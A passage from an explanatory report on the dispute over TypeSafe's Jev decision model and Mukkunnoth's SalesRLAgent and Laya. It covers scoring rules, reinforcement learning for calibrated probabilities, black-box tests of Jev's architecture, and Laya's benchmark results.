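Proper rules also give a lower penalty to informative probabilities than to merely calibrated ones. The model from the first section, which returns 0.10 for every ticket because one in ten asks for a refund, has an average Brier penalty of 0.09. Another model might return 0.8 for ten tickets out of a hundred, eight of which ask for a refund, and about 0.02 for the other ninety, two of which do. It is also calibrated, but its average penalty is only 0.036.

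*The Hitchhiker's Guide* says that accuracy isn't a proper scoring rule, but by the guide's own definition it is proper, though not strictly proper. If a model gets one point for landing on the right side of 0.5, reporting the true probability maximizes its expected reward, but so does reporting any other probability on the same side of 0.5.

### Which kind of reward did SalesRLAgent have?

Nandakishor M's SalesRLAgent paper describes the reward only by stating that "Rewards measure the accuracy of these predictions" and, later, that the reward functions were "carefully constructed". This description fits several rewards with quite different effects.

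If "accuracy" has its usual meaning, the reward was proper but not strictly proper. If it means 1 minus the distance between the estimate and the outcome, the reward equals the probability given to the correct answer, and the estimate with the highest expected reward is always 0 or 1. Squaring the distance would turn the reward into the Brier score, which is strictly proper. A programmer could choose either version without much thought.

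The paper is also unclear about whether the estimate was compared with the conversation's outcome or with the synthetic probability attached to each turn. If it was compared with the synthetic probability, even the plain distance would have been harmless, because the best estimate would be that probability itself. But the model would then have learned only to imitate the synthetic numbers.

The 2025 SalesRLAgent paper doesn't mention calibration or scoring rules, and none of its 16 references is about either. If the idea in dispute is a reward for calibrated probabilities, the paper is too vague to show whether SalesRLAgent had it. Maier reports, from its documentation, that Laya uses strictly proper scoring rules, but Mukkunnoth built Laya only after Jev's launch.

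### From a score to a training step

Reinforcement learning uses the score to train the model by trial and error. After the model produces a probability, the training program makes small random changes to that probability, scores each variant against the known answer, and adjusts the model towards the variants that scored better.

Suppose a model returns a 0.95 probability that a payout ticket is urgent. Before the softmax, the gap between the raw numbers for "yes" and "no" is 2.94. The program tries one variant with the gap 0.4 higher, which gives a probability of 0.966, and one with it 0.4 lower, which gives 0.927. Under the logarithmic rule, the higher variant scores better by 0.041 on a ticket that was urgent, and the lower variant scores better by 0.759 on one that wasn't. Urgent tickets outnumber the others seven to three, but the difference on the others is large enough that the probability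 goes down on average.

Ordinary training reaches the same result without the guessing. It minimises cross-entropy, −ln *q*ᵧ, which is the same as maximising the logarithmic score, ln *q*ᵧ, so most classifiers of the past few decades already learned from a strictly proper rule. Because the formula is smooth, calculus gives the exact adjustment to the raw number, *y* − *q*, where *y* is 1 for yes and 0 for no. The adjustment is +0.05 on an urgent ticket and −0.95 on the rest. The trial-and-error version estimates these adjustments. Dividing its reward differences by the 0.8 between the variants gives sizes of 0.051 and 0.949.

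Reinforcement learning helps when the score can't be differentiated directly, for instance when a model writes out its reasoning before giving a confidence. Each word is a discrete choice, so calculus can't trace how a small change in the model would change the score through the text it writes. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani et al., 2026) trains language models of this kind with a method called RLCR. The model gets 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the squared gap between its stated confidence and that 1 or 0. At 0.7 confidence, a right answer scores 0.91 and a wrong one scores −0.49. The paper finds that ordinary reinforcement learning makes calibration worse, while RLCR improves it with no loss of accuracy.

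In a second case, the model gets feedback on only one answer. *Hidden Risks of Jev* (2026), a security study, describes Eve-RLCD, an independent imitation of TypeSafe's method. After supervised training, the model picks one answer at random according to its own probabilities and is told only whether that answer is right or wrong. If it is wrong, the model receives a penalty equal to the probability it had given that answer.

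Jev doesn't clearly fit either case. It doesn't write out its reasoning, and if the training data contain the correct option, the exact adjustment can be calculated directly. TypeSafe may still find reinforcement learning useful for reasons it hasn't explained, but the need for it isn't obvious.

Deka (2026), in *From Retrieval to Typed Decisions*, tested the training recipe published for Laya, which adds a trial-and-error term to cross-entropy. He trained the same medical text encoder with that recipe and with plain cross-entropy, using the same data and schedule and three runs for each setup. On a scale where guessing scores 0 and perfection 100, the Laya recipe scored 2.5 to 3 points lower than cross-entropy, depending on how he attached the answer layer.

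Most of that deficit came from an implementation detail. The recipe divides the reward differences by their spread, which shrinks as the program reduces the random changes during training. By the end, the trial-and-error term is 14 to 15 times too large and outweighs the cross-entropy. An estimator without this division recovered most of the lost accuracy.

The reinforcement recipe produced better-calibrated probabilities straight out of training in one of the two setups, with an average gap between confidence and accuracy of 7.0 points against 9.3. Deka then applied temperature scaling, a standard correction that divides all the raw numbers by one constant fitted on held-out examples. Afterwards every method had a gap between 3.6 and 4.4 points, and none was clearly better than cross-entropy. Deka took his settings from Laya, ran this comparison on one encoder and had no access to TypeSafe's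 method, so the result is weak evidence about Jev. It does suggest that "trained with reinforcement learning for calibration" is a weak selling point until someone compares it with the plain alternative. *Chinese Decision* (2026), which presents a family of such models, states that it never measured what its reinforcement term contributes.

### Why a proper rule isn't a guarantee

Many modern networks are overconfident, even though nearly every classifier learns from a strictly proper rule. Such a rule guarantees that honest probabilities score best on average over all possible cases, but training uses only a limited number of cases, each with a fixed answer. A large network can almost memorise its training tickets, so it scores best on them by giving the right answers probabilities close to 1. It then gives similarly high probabilities on new tickets, where that confidence isn't justified.

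*The Hitchhiker's Guide* is inconsistent on this point. It says that models trained on the logarithmic score have a direct incentive to be calibrated, but that cross-entropy classifiers lack one, although cross-entropy is the logarithmic score. It also credits RLCD with calibration "by construction". It later says, more carefully, that a proper scoring rule supplies only the incentive, and that the result depends on model size, data, optimisation and how far real use differs from training.

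Small programming choices can weaken even the incentive to give honest probabilities. *Chinese Decision* cuts off its logarithmic reward at −9.21, the logarithm of 0.0001, presumably because an infinite penalty would wreck the training. Once the correct answer's probability falls below one in ten thousand, lowering it further doesn't reduce the reward, so the paper makes no general claim that its reward is strictly proper. The Brier score has a milder weakness. When a model gives a probability of 0.99 to something false, the adjustment to the raw number behind that probability is about 0.02, compared with 0.99 under cross-entropy. *The Hitchhiker's Guide* presents this damping as protection against overconfidence, but it also slows learning when a model is already confident in a wrong answer.

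Calibration also depends on whether the frequencies a model learned match those of the company using it. In *Jev can't be calibrated*, Molas (2026) imagines two companies that define spam the same way but receive different mail. Jev gives both the same probability for the same message, so it can be calibrated for one and not for the other. The title's "can't" is too strong, since a model might happen to be calibrated for a particular company, but no reward used at TypeSafe can guarantee it.

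### What TypeSafe has disclosed about RLCD

Almeida gave the method's name and goal at Jev's launch. In his comparison table, he described it as optimising for "answers with epistemically honest probabilities on System One tasks", and contrasted this with training on human preferences and training on results that a program can verify. The table doesn't include a formula.

Almeida had said slightly more in a pre-launch conference talk that AI Engineer wrote up. An audience member asked whether the approach was a form of reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, which trains a model on whether its final answer is correct. Almeida said no, because its target was calibrated decisions. Asked whether rewards come throughout the process or only at the end, he confirmed neither. He said the problem came from training for human approval, because reward models easily detect visible doubt and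 give it lower scores. He didn't blame pre-training, the earlier stage in which a model absorbs knowledge from large amounts of text.

*Hidden Risks of Jev* says that TypeSafe has not disclosed the format of the training examples, the reward function or the loss. *The Hitchhiker's Guide* includes strictly proper scoring rules among four principles that it says TypeSafe has disclosed, but the launch table doesn't support this. The guide may well be right that TypeSafe uses proper rules, since they are the obvious way to pursue the stated goal, but that would be a good inference rather than something TypeSafe disclosed.

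In *What Is RLCD?*, Zhang (2026) also has to guess at the method, and reads it as an extension of reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. A standard reward model learns from pairs of answers and gives the probability that people would prefer one to the other. Zhang suggests that RLCD extends the pair to a list of any length, conditioned on the caller's question. The softmax is the usual formula for picking one winner from a list, so this reading leads to the same arithmetic as a choice question. It's plausible, but so are several other readings.

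The abbreviation RLCD can also refer to an unrelated method. On a tutorial page titled *RLCD*, it stands for Reinforcement Learning from Contrastive Distillation, which trains language models on pairs of outputs from contrasting prompts.

### Scoring forecasts, 1950 to 1969

The mathematics of honest probabilities comes from meteorology and statistics. Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau published the Brier score in 1950, in a paper on verifying weather forecasts. One day's weather can't prove a forecast of "70% chance of rain" right or wrong, so the bureau needed a way to grade such forecasts.

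Maier also names the statistician I. J. Good, whose 1952 paper *Rational Decisions* proposed a logarithmic payment rule to encourage people to estimate probabilities accurately. In 1969, Edward Epstein extended forecast scoring to ordered categories with the ranked probability score. All the rules in Laya's reward were standard long before either party to the dispute started work. If RLCD uses them, as everyone assumes, they came from the same earlier research.

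### From fixed classifiers to arbitrary questions

Classifiers that return probabilities without generating text are older than language models, but the closest ancestor of the current ones is BERT, which Google published in 2018. BERT is an encoder, a network in which every word can draw on the words before and after it. It first learns from large amounts of text by filling in masked words. A programmer then adds a small layer that turns the representation at a special first position into one raw number per category, and a softmax converts those numbers into probabilities. *The Hitchhiker's Guide* puts the time this takes at 5 to 50 milliseconds. So BERT already had the part of Jev that Mukkunnoth calls non-autoregressive, and the SalesRLAgent paper lists BERT among its references. Like any trained classifier, though, BERT was limited to a fixed set of categories.

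Yin and colleagues removed that restriction in 2019 with a task called textual entailment, in which a model reads two passages and estimates whether the first implies the second. To sort the payouts ticket, a program pairs it with "This message is about billing", then with "This message is about a technical fault", and so on, and compares the results. Each pairing is almost exactly a noul question, and the caller can write any label without training the model on it.

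The drawback is that the model has to process the whole ticket again for each option, so a choice among 255 options takes 255 runs. The options also never appear together, so the model can't compare "billing" with "account" directly.

A method that takes less computing turns the ticket and the options into embeddings and picks the option closest to the ticket. In Deka's results, encoders built for search, with no training on the tasks, did clearly better than chance when the options differed in content, such as names of diseases. When the options were "yes" and "no", none of the encoders was reliably better than chance. A sentence and its denial are about the same subject, so their embeddings are nearly identical.

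### Reading the answer off a language model

General language models can also provide probabilities. If the prompt lists the options as A, B and C and asks for a letter, a program can read the model's probabilities for those three letters before the model writes anything. The 2020 paper that introduced MMLU, a large exam-style benchmark, tested GPT-3 this way, and the method became common for multiple-choice tests.

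Deußer, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev*, used the same technique to give two open models the same requests as Jev. They gave each option a single-token code and rescaled the probabilities of those codes to add up to 1. This discarded very little, because in the typical case one model had 99.7% of its probability on the valid codes and the other practically 100%. They could also reproduce Jev's kind of confidence value, because the formula in TypeSafe's documentation uses only the number of options *K* and the highest probability: (*K* × *p*ₘₐₓ − 1)/(*K* − 1). For the ticket that Jev assigned to billing, one of four teams, with a probability of 0.97, the formula gives 0.96.

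For a short list of options, this technique gives a language model's exact probabilities after one run, which undercuts one of the arguments for decision models. *The Hitchhiker's Guide* considers estimating a probability by asking a language model the same question repeatedly and counting the answers. Getting within 0.05 of the model's own probability takes 385 tries, and getting within 0.01 takes 9,604. Since each try costs fifty times as much as running a decision model, the guide concludes that the language model is 19,000 to 480,000 times as expensive.

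Ordinary chat models lack training that keeps those probabilities accurate. Deußer and colleagues summarise earlier work as finding that language models can be reasonably well calibrated after pre-training, but that teaching them to follow instructions and please human raters tends to make their calibration worse. OpenAI showed this effect for GPT-4 in its technical report of March 2023. AI Engineer lists GPT-4 among the projects Almeida worked on, so he could easily have learned about the problem while he was at OpenAI. *MedJev* (2026), a study of medical decisions, offers some evidence that dedicated training helps. On several benchmarks, its model was better calibrated than the language model it started from, though its probabilities didn't consistently match the frequencies in local patient data.

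Almeida's earlier work contains an even closer precedent. The 2022 InstructGPT paper built its reward model by replacing a language model's final layer, which produces words, with one that outputs a single number. The reward model read a prompt and an answer and returned a score. Putting the difference between two answers' scores through the yes-or-no formula from the first section gave the probability that a person would prefer one answer to the other. Three years before SalesRLAgent, TypeSafe's founder therefore knew of a large model that returned probabilities instead of text.

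### One pass for every option

By 2024 these lines of work had started to merge. The company Knowledgator released GLiClass, an encoder that takes a text together with a list of labels in ordinary words. The labels come with each request, as in entailment classification, but the encoder processes them and the text in a single pass. Each label has its own marker token, and a small layer scores each label.

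A paper about GLiClass, which followed in August 2025, also describes training with PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm that Mukkunnoth says he used. A year before Jev, then, a small, open model could already take arbitrary labels, answer in one pass and learn by reinforcement. But GLiClass's labels are less expressive than Jev's questions, and it has no equivalent of the score type.

Researchers had also combined reinforcement learning with scoring rules before SalesRLAgent came out. In Band and colleagues' *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (2024), the reward depends on how good a forecast someone could make after reading the model's text. In early March 2025, a few weeks before Mukkunnoth's paper, Stangel and colleagues published *Rewarding Doubt*, which treats a language model's stated confidence as a bet and penalises the model when that confidence is too high or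 too low. Both methods anticipate the idea in RLCD's name, but not Jev as a whole, because they apply to models that write.

### What neither side can claim

| Element | Public before SalesRLAgent | Year |
|---|---|---|
| Scores that favour true probabilities | Brier; Good | 1950; 1952 |
| A score for ordered answers | Epstein | 1969 |
| Probabilities from a neural network, without writing | BERT classifiers | 2018 |
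| Options in the caller's own words | Entailment classifiers | 2019 |
| Option probabilities from a general language model in one run | MMLU tests of GPT-3 | 2020 |
| A language model with its word output replaced by a number | InstructGPT's reward model | 2022 |
| All the options in a single pass | GLiClass | 2024 |
| Reinforcement learning on calibrated confidence | Band and colleagues | 2024 |

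Every element in the table was public before 30 March 2025, so neither Mukkunnoth nor TypeSafe can have invented any of them. In its broadest version, Mukkunnoth's claim describes a model that reads text and returns probabilities without generating an answer. BERT classifiers had done this for more than six years by then. Almeida's contrast between calibrated probabilities and chat models that merely sound confident was also already public.

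Older methods can still be combined in new ways. Mukkunnoth's narrow 2025 claim about predicting sales may well hold. Deka credits Jev with introducing typed decisions, which allow choice, score and noul questions in one request. No older system described here offered all three types while also taking several questions about one text at once and returning a probability for each. Combining these features in a service that programmers can use without training data looks like TypeSafe's own contribution.

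While the reward is secret, it is impossible to say whether Jev's training is also new. It could be a real advance, or cross-entropy training on a large, well-chosen set of questions with some reinforcement learning added.

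## What outside tests reveal about how Jev is built

Jev's architecture is secret, as is its training reward, but anyone with an account can send it requests, and its answers and response times give some evidence of how it works. This evidence matters for the copying claim because if TypeSafe had taken more than a general idea from Mukkunnoth, Jev's architecture would probably resemble SalesRLAgent's.

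### What a closed model gives away

In a timing test, an experimenter changes one part of a request and measures how long the reply takes. If fifty questions take barely longer than one, the service probably isn't processing them one after another. In an answer test, the experimenter makes a change that would affect the answer under one design but not under another. If adding a question about refunds shifts the answer to a question about urgency, the model isn't answering the two questions independently.

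Tests like these are good at ruling out designs but much worse at identifying the actual one, because quite different networks can return the same answers in the same time. Response times also depend on the internet connection, the wait for a free processor and any use of stored results. The tests cover the whole service, including ordinary code around the model that may split or rearrange requests. They show very little about the number of parameters, the training data or the model that TypeSafe started from.

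Jev's answers also vary a little between identical requests. *Typed Decision Models* cites a study in which 4 of 510 labels changed on an exact repeat, so one changed answer proves nothing unless the experimenter knows how often answers change when the request stays the same. Rounding probabilities to two decimals also hides how much more likely one option is than another. An option shown as 0.01 could be anywhere from 0.005 to 0.015, so an option shown as 0.97 could be from about 64 to 195 times as likely.

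Hume published the best-known attempt to work out Jev's design from outside on 17 September, within days of its launch. It draws on about 10,000 requests, TypeSafe's documentation and older research. The requests varied the length of the state and the order of the questions, among other things. Almost anyone could afford this kind of study. At the list price that Botmonster Tech gives, $0.042 per million input tokens, 10,000 requests of 1,000 tokens each would cost 42 cents.

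Hume concludes that Jev is a causal transformer adapted for decisions. (The transformer is the network design behind nearly all current language models.) In this account, Jev reads the state once, handles each question in a separate branch, lets the options influence one another, and reads the probabilities directly from the network. It probably also uses a sparse mixture of experts. Hume calls the account "quite speculative", despite describing Jev's architecture as "unmasked" in the title, and some parts are much better supported than others.

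### Questions kept apart

The claim that Jev handles each question in a request separately has the strongest support, because TypeSafe documents it and outside tests agree. Testers ask a question alone, then alongside others, and check whether the answers differ more than they do between identical requests. *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* (2026), a preregistered study of Jev 1.13.0, found that questions in the same request are isolated from one another. In *Bongard*, a report on an open decision model, Ding, Jin and Ji (2026) sort Hume's findings by type of evidence and list this one as observed.

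TypeSafe's input limits are also consistent with a design in which each branch contains the state and a single question. According to Botmonster Tech, a request can hold 64,000 tokens in total, but the state plus the longest question must stay within 32,000. If Jev read all the questions as one continuous text, the longest one would have no special importance.

### Reading the state once

As a transformer processes a text, it stores intermediate results for every token in a key-value cache, so it can reuse them when processing later tokens instead of recomputing them. In Hume's design, all the questions share the same cache of the state, and the service runs their branches together as a batch.

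With a state of *S* tokens and *Q* questions of *q* tokens each, the amount of text to process is

$$\text{separate requests: } Q(S+q) \qquad \text{shared state: } S+Qq$$

For a 10,000-token incident report and 50 questions of 40 tokens each, separate requests use 50 × 10,040 = 502,000 tokens. Sharing the state reduces this to 10,000 + 2,000 = 12,000, about 42 times fewer. The size of the reduction depends on the state being long. For a 100-token support ticket with four 40-token questions, sharing reduces the total from 560 tokens to 260.

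Token counts slightly overstate the benefit of sharing, because every question token still attends to all 10,000 state tokens. A causal model compares about 2.5 billion pairs of tokens with separate requests and 70 million with sharing, a factor of 36 fewer.

So TypeSafe has a strong reason to share the state, but the evidence that it does so is only moderate. Hume puts shared computation among the best-supported parts of the account, while Ding and colleagues more accurately mark it as "suggested by latency". In a study of contracts that *Typed Decision Models* cites, asking Jev for 17 labels at once instead of one raised the median response time from 1.15 to 1.22 seconds. If Jev had reread the contract for each label in turn, each of the 16 extra readings would have taken about 4 milliseconds, which is implausibly fast for a large model. However, TypeSafe could also have run 17 copies in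 parallel, each reading the contract, and the customer would notice no difference except perhaps in the price.

Visual Jev, an open image model that TypeSafe didn't make, gives an idea of how much time running questions side by side can save. Its developers measured the time per question for 32 questions about one image. Batching the questions and sharing the image was 8.9 times faster than asking them one at a time, and 3.4 times faster than batching without sharing, so batching alone was about 2.6 times faster. They could separate the two effects because they controlled the server, and nobody outside TypeSafe can do that with Jev.

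### Is the backbone causal?

A causal model lets each token draw only on earlier ones. Hume explains that during prefill, the stage when the model processes a prompt, it can still handle all the tokens together in each layer because they already exist. A mask stops every position from using later ones. The model has to work one token at a time only when generating text, and a decision model stops before that.

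Causal attention suits a shared state because the state comes first and can't attend to the questions that follow, so its representation is the same whatever the caller asks. *Small Heads, Strong Decisions* (2026), a comparison of open designs, describes the alternative, in which state tokens can also attend to the question. Each question then produces a different representation of the state, so the model can't reuse the cache.

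But other designs can share the state too. In Ding and colleagues' model, an encoder reads the state in both directions, and a separate decoder branch answers each question. In the final version, the encoder also reads the questions' instructions, so the questions can slightly influence one another, which wouldn't fit Jev. The earlier versions encoded only the state and kept the questions fully apart. *Verdict* (2026) describes another open, encoder-based model that answers several questions in a single pass by preventing the state from attending to them. This lowers accuracy by 0.9 to 3.5 points on two reading-comprehension tests.

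| Observation about Jev | Causal model with a shared cache | Encoder for the state, decoder branches for the questions | Encoder that rereads the state with each question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions don't affect one another | Fits | Fits, if the encoder sees only the state | Fits |
| Extra questions add little time | Fits | Fits | Fits only if the copies run side by side |
| Extra options change the odds between the others | Fits | Fits | Fits |
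| The order of options matters | Fits | Fits | Possible |

The causal backbone is therefore a reasonable guess, especially since most large pretrained language models are causal. Accuracy doesn't settle the matter. When Ding and colleagues forced a small version of their encoder to read forwards only, its accuracy fell from 69.8% to 64.6%. But that encoder had been trained to read in both directions and its weights were frozen, so the test was bound to favour reading in both directions.

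A better test might be to send a long state, then resend it once with its last word changed and once with its first word changed. A causal model can reuse its results for everything before the changed word, so it could reply much faster after the late change than after the early one. A model that reads in both directions would have to start again in either case. The test would work only if TypeSafe keeps caches between requests, but the difference could be large enough to see despite network delays. On the small model that Ding and colleagues tested, reusing a stored state of 1,924 tokens cut the response time from 1,165 to 115 milliseconds.

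### Options that influence one another

In the softmax example from the first section, "payments", "account" and "other" had raw numbers of 3.4, 0.7 and 0, so "payments" was about 15 times as likely as "account". Suppose the caller adds "sales", and the model gives it a raw number of 2. The probability of "payments" falls from 0.91 to 0.74 and that of "account" from 0.06 to 0.05, but "payments" is still about 15 times as likely as "account". As long as the model scores each option separately, adding an option reduces the probabilities of all the others by the same proportion, so the odds between them don't change.

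Jev doesn't behave like this. *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* compared the odds between the correct option and its strongest rival before and after adding other options to the list. Every addition changed the odds by more than the variation between identical runs, and the distortion grew each time the list doubled. An option similar to the rival took probability from the rival, and a paraphrase split the probability of the option it repeated without reducing that of the correct one. The effect disappeared when the researchers asked a separate yes-or-no question about each option, but accuracy fell by about nine points.

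This is strong evidence that the options interact before Jev produces its final probabilities. It doesn't show whether they interact inside the network or in a later comparison step. TypeSafe has disclosed that, for long lists, Jev scores the options independently and then makes an explicit choice. None of the 28 papers that *Typed Decision Models* reviews tested that procedure.

The position of an option also affects Jev's choice. Munot (2026), in *When Multiple Choices Are Correct*, gave Jev lists containing five copies of one correct option, which differed only in a random identifier. If position had no effect, Jev would pick each place in the list about 20% of the time. On questions from HotpotQA, which asks for the passages that support an answer, Jev picked the first copy 66% of the time. On human-rights cases, it picked the last copy 56% of the time. Munot also cites TypeSafe's statement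 that the order of choices can affect Jev's answer.

One would expect a causal backbone to show a position effect, since earlier options can affect how the model processes the last one but not the reverse, but an encoder that tracks word order could show one too. A preference that reverses between datasets is hard to explain with either design.

### JevCascade and changes to the menu

*JevCascade* (Li and Chen, 2026) studies how "prefill-only" decision models respond when a developer removes options. It proposes predicting the new answer from the old probabilities, without a second request. If Jev gave 0.91 to "payments", 0.06 to "account" and 0.03 to "other", and a developer removed "payments", the prediction would be "account", with a probability of 0.06/(0.06 + 0.03) = 0.67.

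The method was tested on six families of open models, with 91 menu changes across 16 datasets. In the headline result, predicted accuracy came within 4.2 points of measured accuracy, and it was exact for one family when the menus didn't depend on the model's earlier answers. That result is generous, because the error reached 14.2 points when the menu consisted of the model's own top candidates. The method also predicts only which option comes first. Using the old probabilities themselves to estimate accuracy gave an average error of 21 points.

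Li and Chen's explanation is that a decision model has an independent scorer for each option, so changing the menu changes only which scorers the program uses. An ordinary language model has the menu in its prompt, and Li and Chen's predictions for two such models were off by 1.6 to 15.8 points. The explanation can't hold for all their decision models. One of them, this-that, gives its options short codes, which are meaningless without the menu, so the model must take the menu as input too.

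Despite its name, JevCascade didn't test Jev, and the study of added options shows that fully independent scorers alone can't explain Jev's results. Jev's ranking may still be fairly stable when its odds are not. In a related check on three commercial models including Jev, Munot removed the top correct option and rescaled the probabilities of the rest. On average, the rescaled probability of the next correct option differed from the model's new probability for it by 0.01 to 0.13, depending on the model and dataset.

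Asking the same model again with the options shuffled improves calibration but hardly changes accuracy, so Li and Chen send the least certain cases to a larger model. This is the "cascade" in the title. On a set of customer requests with 150 categories, the cascade reached 76.0% accuracy at 2.4 times the cost of one run of the small model, while averaging shuffled runs reached 65.2% at twice the cost.

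### Direct probabilities and the mixture of experts

There is good evidence that Jev reads its probabilities directly. It returns a number for every option, writes no text, and charges nothing for output. *ZeRO-Prefill* (2026), a paper on running large models efficiently, treats this pricing as a sign that the whole cost lies in processing the input. Jev could have a purpose-built final layer, or it could use an ordinary language model's scores for the letters A, B and C. Callers would see the same kind of output either way. The choice may not matter much, since both methods had an accuracy of 0.761 in a matched comparison that *Typed Decision Models* cites.

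Hume's claim that Jev uses a mixture of experts is the weakest part of the account, and Hume calls it the least certain. In such a network, each layer contains many smaller networks, the "experts", and a router sends each token to only a few of them. The model can therefore store a lot of knowledge without using all its parameters on every token. Hume's main argument, which isn't based on any measurement of Jev, is that this design suits decision models so well that it would be strange if TypeSafe hadn't used it.

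Jev's low price is consistent with a mixture of experts, but also with a smaller model or a company willing to lose money on early customers. The small differences between its answers to identical requests are no better as evidence. Routing between experts can cause them when a server handles many customers' requests together, but so can ordinary rounding in a network without experts. *ZeRO-Prefill* offers its software for decision models that use a mixture of experts, but doesn't establish that Jev is one.

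### What TypeSafe has said

TypeSafe describes Jev as a new architecture with a "parallel sampler" and says it is neither small nor an LLM. If "LLM" means any network that started out as a language model, the claim that Jev isn't one contradicts Hume. If it means a system that generates text, a language model with its text output removed would not count as an LLM, and Hume could be right. The claim that Jev is not small counts against a compact encoder like the one behind Laya.

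The disclosures about isolated questions, long lists and the order of options are consistent with Hume's account but don't confirm it. The published studies don't report any statement from TypeSafe accepting or rejecting the causal backbone or the mixture of experts. *Typed Decision Models* concludes that outside evidence can neither confirm nor refute the company's claims about its architecture.

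### What this means for the copying claim

If Hume is broadly right, Jev and SalesRLAgent are built very differently. In Hume's version of Jev, a large pretrained network reads the input, and every token of the state is available to each question, whereas SalesRLAgent runs small networks on third-party embeddings. The two could still share the broad idea of returning a probability without writing an answer.

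The tests also provide some evidence independent of Hume's account. The simplest way to extend SalesRLAgent to arbitrary options would be to compare an embedding of each option with that of the state. An open model called CLM, which Ding and colleagues list, works much like this. An option's similarity to the state doesn't depend on the other options or on its position in the list, so adding options couldn't change the odds between the existing ones. Adding options in Jev does change those odds. Jev therefore isn't just SalesRLAgent with more outputs, though TypeSafe could have added a stage that compares the options.

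The technical differences make it look unlikely that TypeSafe copied the architecture, which is the stronger accusation in the Tom's Hardware summary. They don't prove that TypeSafe had the idea independently, since a company can read a paper and implement its idea differently.

A technical paper or leaked weights could overturn much of this. If they showed an encoder that reads the state in both directions, Hume would be wrong about the causal backbone, but Jev would be no closer to SalesRLAgent. The comparison would change only if Jev compressed the whole state into one fixed embedding before considering the question. Someone could test for this by filling a state with hundreds of unrelated facts and asking about each one. A single embedding loses details as the state grows, so answers about small facts should become much worse. Worse answers would still have to be compared carefully with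 those of other models, because TypeSafe already acknowledges that Jev is less reliable on long inputs, and so are many language models that keep every token.

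## Laya and the other open reproductions

Laya is Mukkunnoth's open answer to Jev. Nandakishor M still called it RL Agent in the post of 18 September 2026 that presented it. ConvAI Innovations offers the weights on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, at *convaiinnovations/laya*, under a licence that permits commercial use.

### How Laya works

Laya comes in several versions, or checkpoints, and Mukkunnoth recommends each for different work.

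| Checkpoint | Encoder | Parameters | Input limit | Recommended for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | ModernBERT-large | 421 million | 512 tokens | Classifying text, screening prompts, sorting email |
| Multilingual | mmBERT-base | 322 million | 1,024 tokens, up to about 8,000 | More than 100 languages |
| Typed decisions | ModernBERT-large | 421 million | 1,024 tokens | Agent logs, customer service, invoices, security alerts |

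ModernBERT and mmBERT are newer relatives of BERT, and Laya reuses their mask token, the placeholder for a missing word. Maier explains that each option gets its own mask token. If a request lists four teams for the ticket about bounced payouts, the input contains four mask tokens. A small layer turns the encoder's representation at each mask token into a raw number, and a softmax converts those four numbers into probabilities. A second question in the same request gets its own softmax.

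Because the options are part of the input, as in GLiClass, callers can change them without retraining the model.

During reinforcement training, the program adds random noise to the raw numbers and rewards the results using the logarithmic and spherical rules, plus the ranked probability score for ordered answers. The REINFORCE algorithm then moves the model towards the noise that scored better than average.

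Suppose the right team is billing, and four noisy variants give it probabilities of 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. Their logarithmic scores are −0.51, −0.36, −0.22 and −0.11, which average −0.30. Relative to this baseline, the variants score −0.21, −0.06, +0.08 and +0.19, so the model moves towards the last two and away from the first two. Without the baseline, all four rewards would be negative and the model would move away from every variant, though less strongly from the better ones. That would still work on average over many examples, but the individual steps would be much noisier.

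Laya doesn't need the separate value network that SalesRLAgent used to supply this baseline. It isn't clear how much the reinforcement learning helps, since Deka got slightly better accuracy with plain cross-entropy.

### The router and the Khmer failure

Laya's software includes a router, a short program that runs before the model and picks a checkpoint based on the text's writing system. Mukkunnoth added it after testing the English checkpoint on 51 languages with MASSIVE, a collection of translated commands for voice assistants. Each question had 20 options, so random guessing would be right 5% of the time.

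On 100 questions in Khmer, the English checkpoint got none right, with an average confidence of 95.2%. It got 6% right in Hebrew at 96.4% confidence, and 10% in Hindi at 94.1%. Mukkunnoth blames ModernBERT's vocabulary, which breaks non-Latin scripts into fragments that carry little meaning. Average confidence was at least 88.5% in all 51 languages, so a program that accepted only confident answers would have let through nearly all of these errors.

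He deserves credit for publishing that result, and the router is a sensible fix for it. The multilingual checkpoint did better than three times chance in 45 of the languages, compared with 23 for the English one. But three times chance is only 15% accuracy, and a router based on scripts can't detect a subject or a rule that the model handles badly.

SalesRLAgent's confidence module was meant to flag unfamiliar input of this kind. Laya's confidence value, like Jev's, comes from the probabilities alone.

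### What Mukkunnoth took from Jev and from his own papers

Laya takes its request format from TypeSafe, along with the question types, the word "noul" and the name RLCD. Lyn Fatt (2026) reports in *LayaPHP* that Laya's server accepts Jev-style requests. With Unsloth, a program for running models locally, developers can switch existing code from Jev to Laya by changing the server address and the access key. The code can still ask for "jev-latest", and Laya will answer. Ollaya's *Run decision models locally* advertises a similar tool and says that TypeSafe's official Python kit works with it unchanged.

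The imitation isn't perfect. Unsloth warns developers not to reuse confidence thresholds from Jev, because Laya calculates confidence differently. In its example, a customer wants a refund today, and Laya gives probabilities of 0.9045 to "today", 0.0915 to "soon" and 0.004 to "not urgent". The confidence value is 0.698. TypeSafe's formula would give 0.857 for the same probabilities. Unsloth's figure matches a measure based on entropy, which takes every option into account:

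$$1 + \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{K} p_i \ln p_i}{\ln K}$$

A program that acts when confidence exceeds 0.8 would act under one formula but not the other. The figures in Ollaya's example follow TypeSafe's formula, so the same model can return different confidence values depending on which tool runs it.

It's harder to find what Laya takes from the 2025 papers. Mukkunnoth wrote that he built it from everything he had learned from them. Laya does keep two of their broad ideas, getting a probability from a network that writes no text and training that network with reinforcement learning. But it drops the Azure embeddings, the hand-designed sales features, the value network and the module for unfamiliar conversations. As described, Laya looks more like GLiClass with Jev's interface than like a larger SalesRLAgent.

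The only copying that anyone can document in this dispute is Mukkunnoth's copying of TypeSafe's interface. He copied it openly so that existing programs would work, which is common practice among developers. This doesn't refute his claim to have had the broad idea first.

### Laya's published results

Mukkunnoth says on his website that Laya outperforms Jev, but he had no access to Jev and measured none of its figures himself. As Maier points out, every comparison is between Mukkunnoth's own runs and other people's published results.

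| Measure | Laya | Jev, from others' tests |
|---|---|---|
| AG News (news stories, 4 topics), accuracy | 0.950 | 0.910 |
| DAIR Emotion (short messages, 6 emotions), accuracy | 0.595 | 0.480 |
| Banking77 (bank customers' questions), accuracy | 0.425 | 0.870 |
| Calibration error | 0.466, or 0.081 after adjustment | 0.246 |
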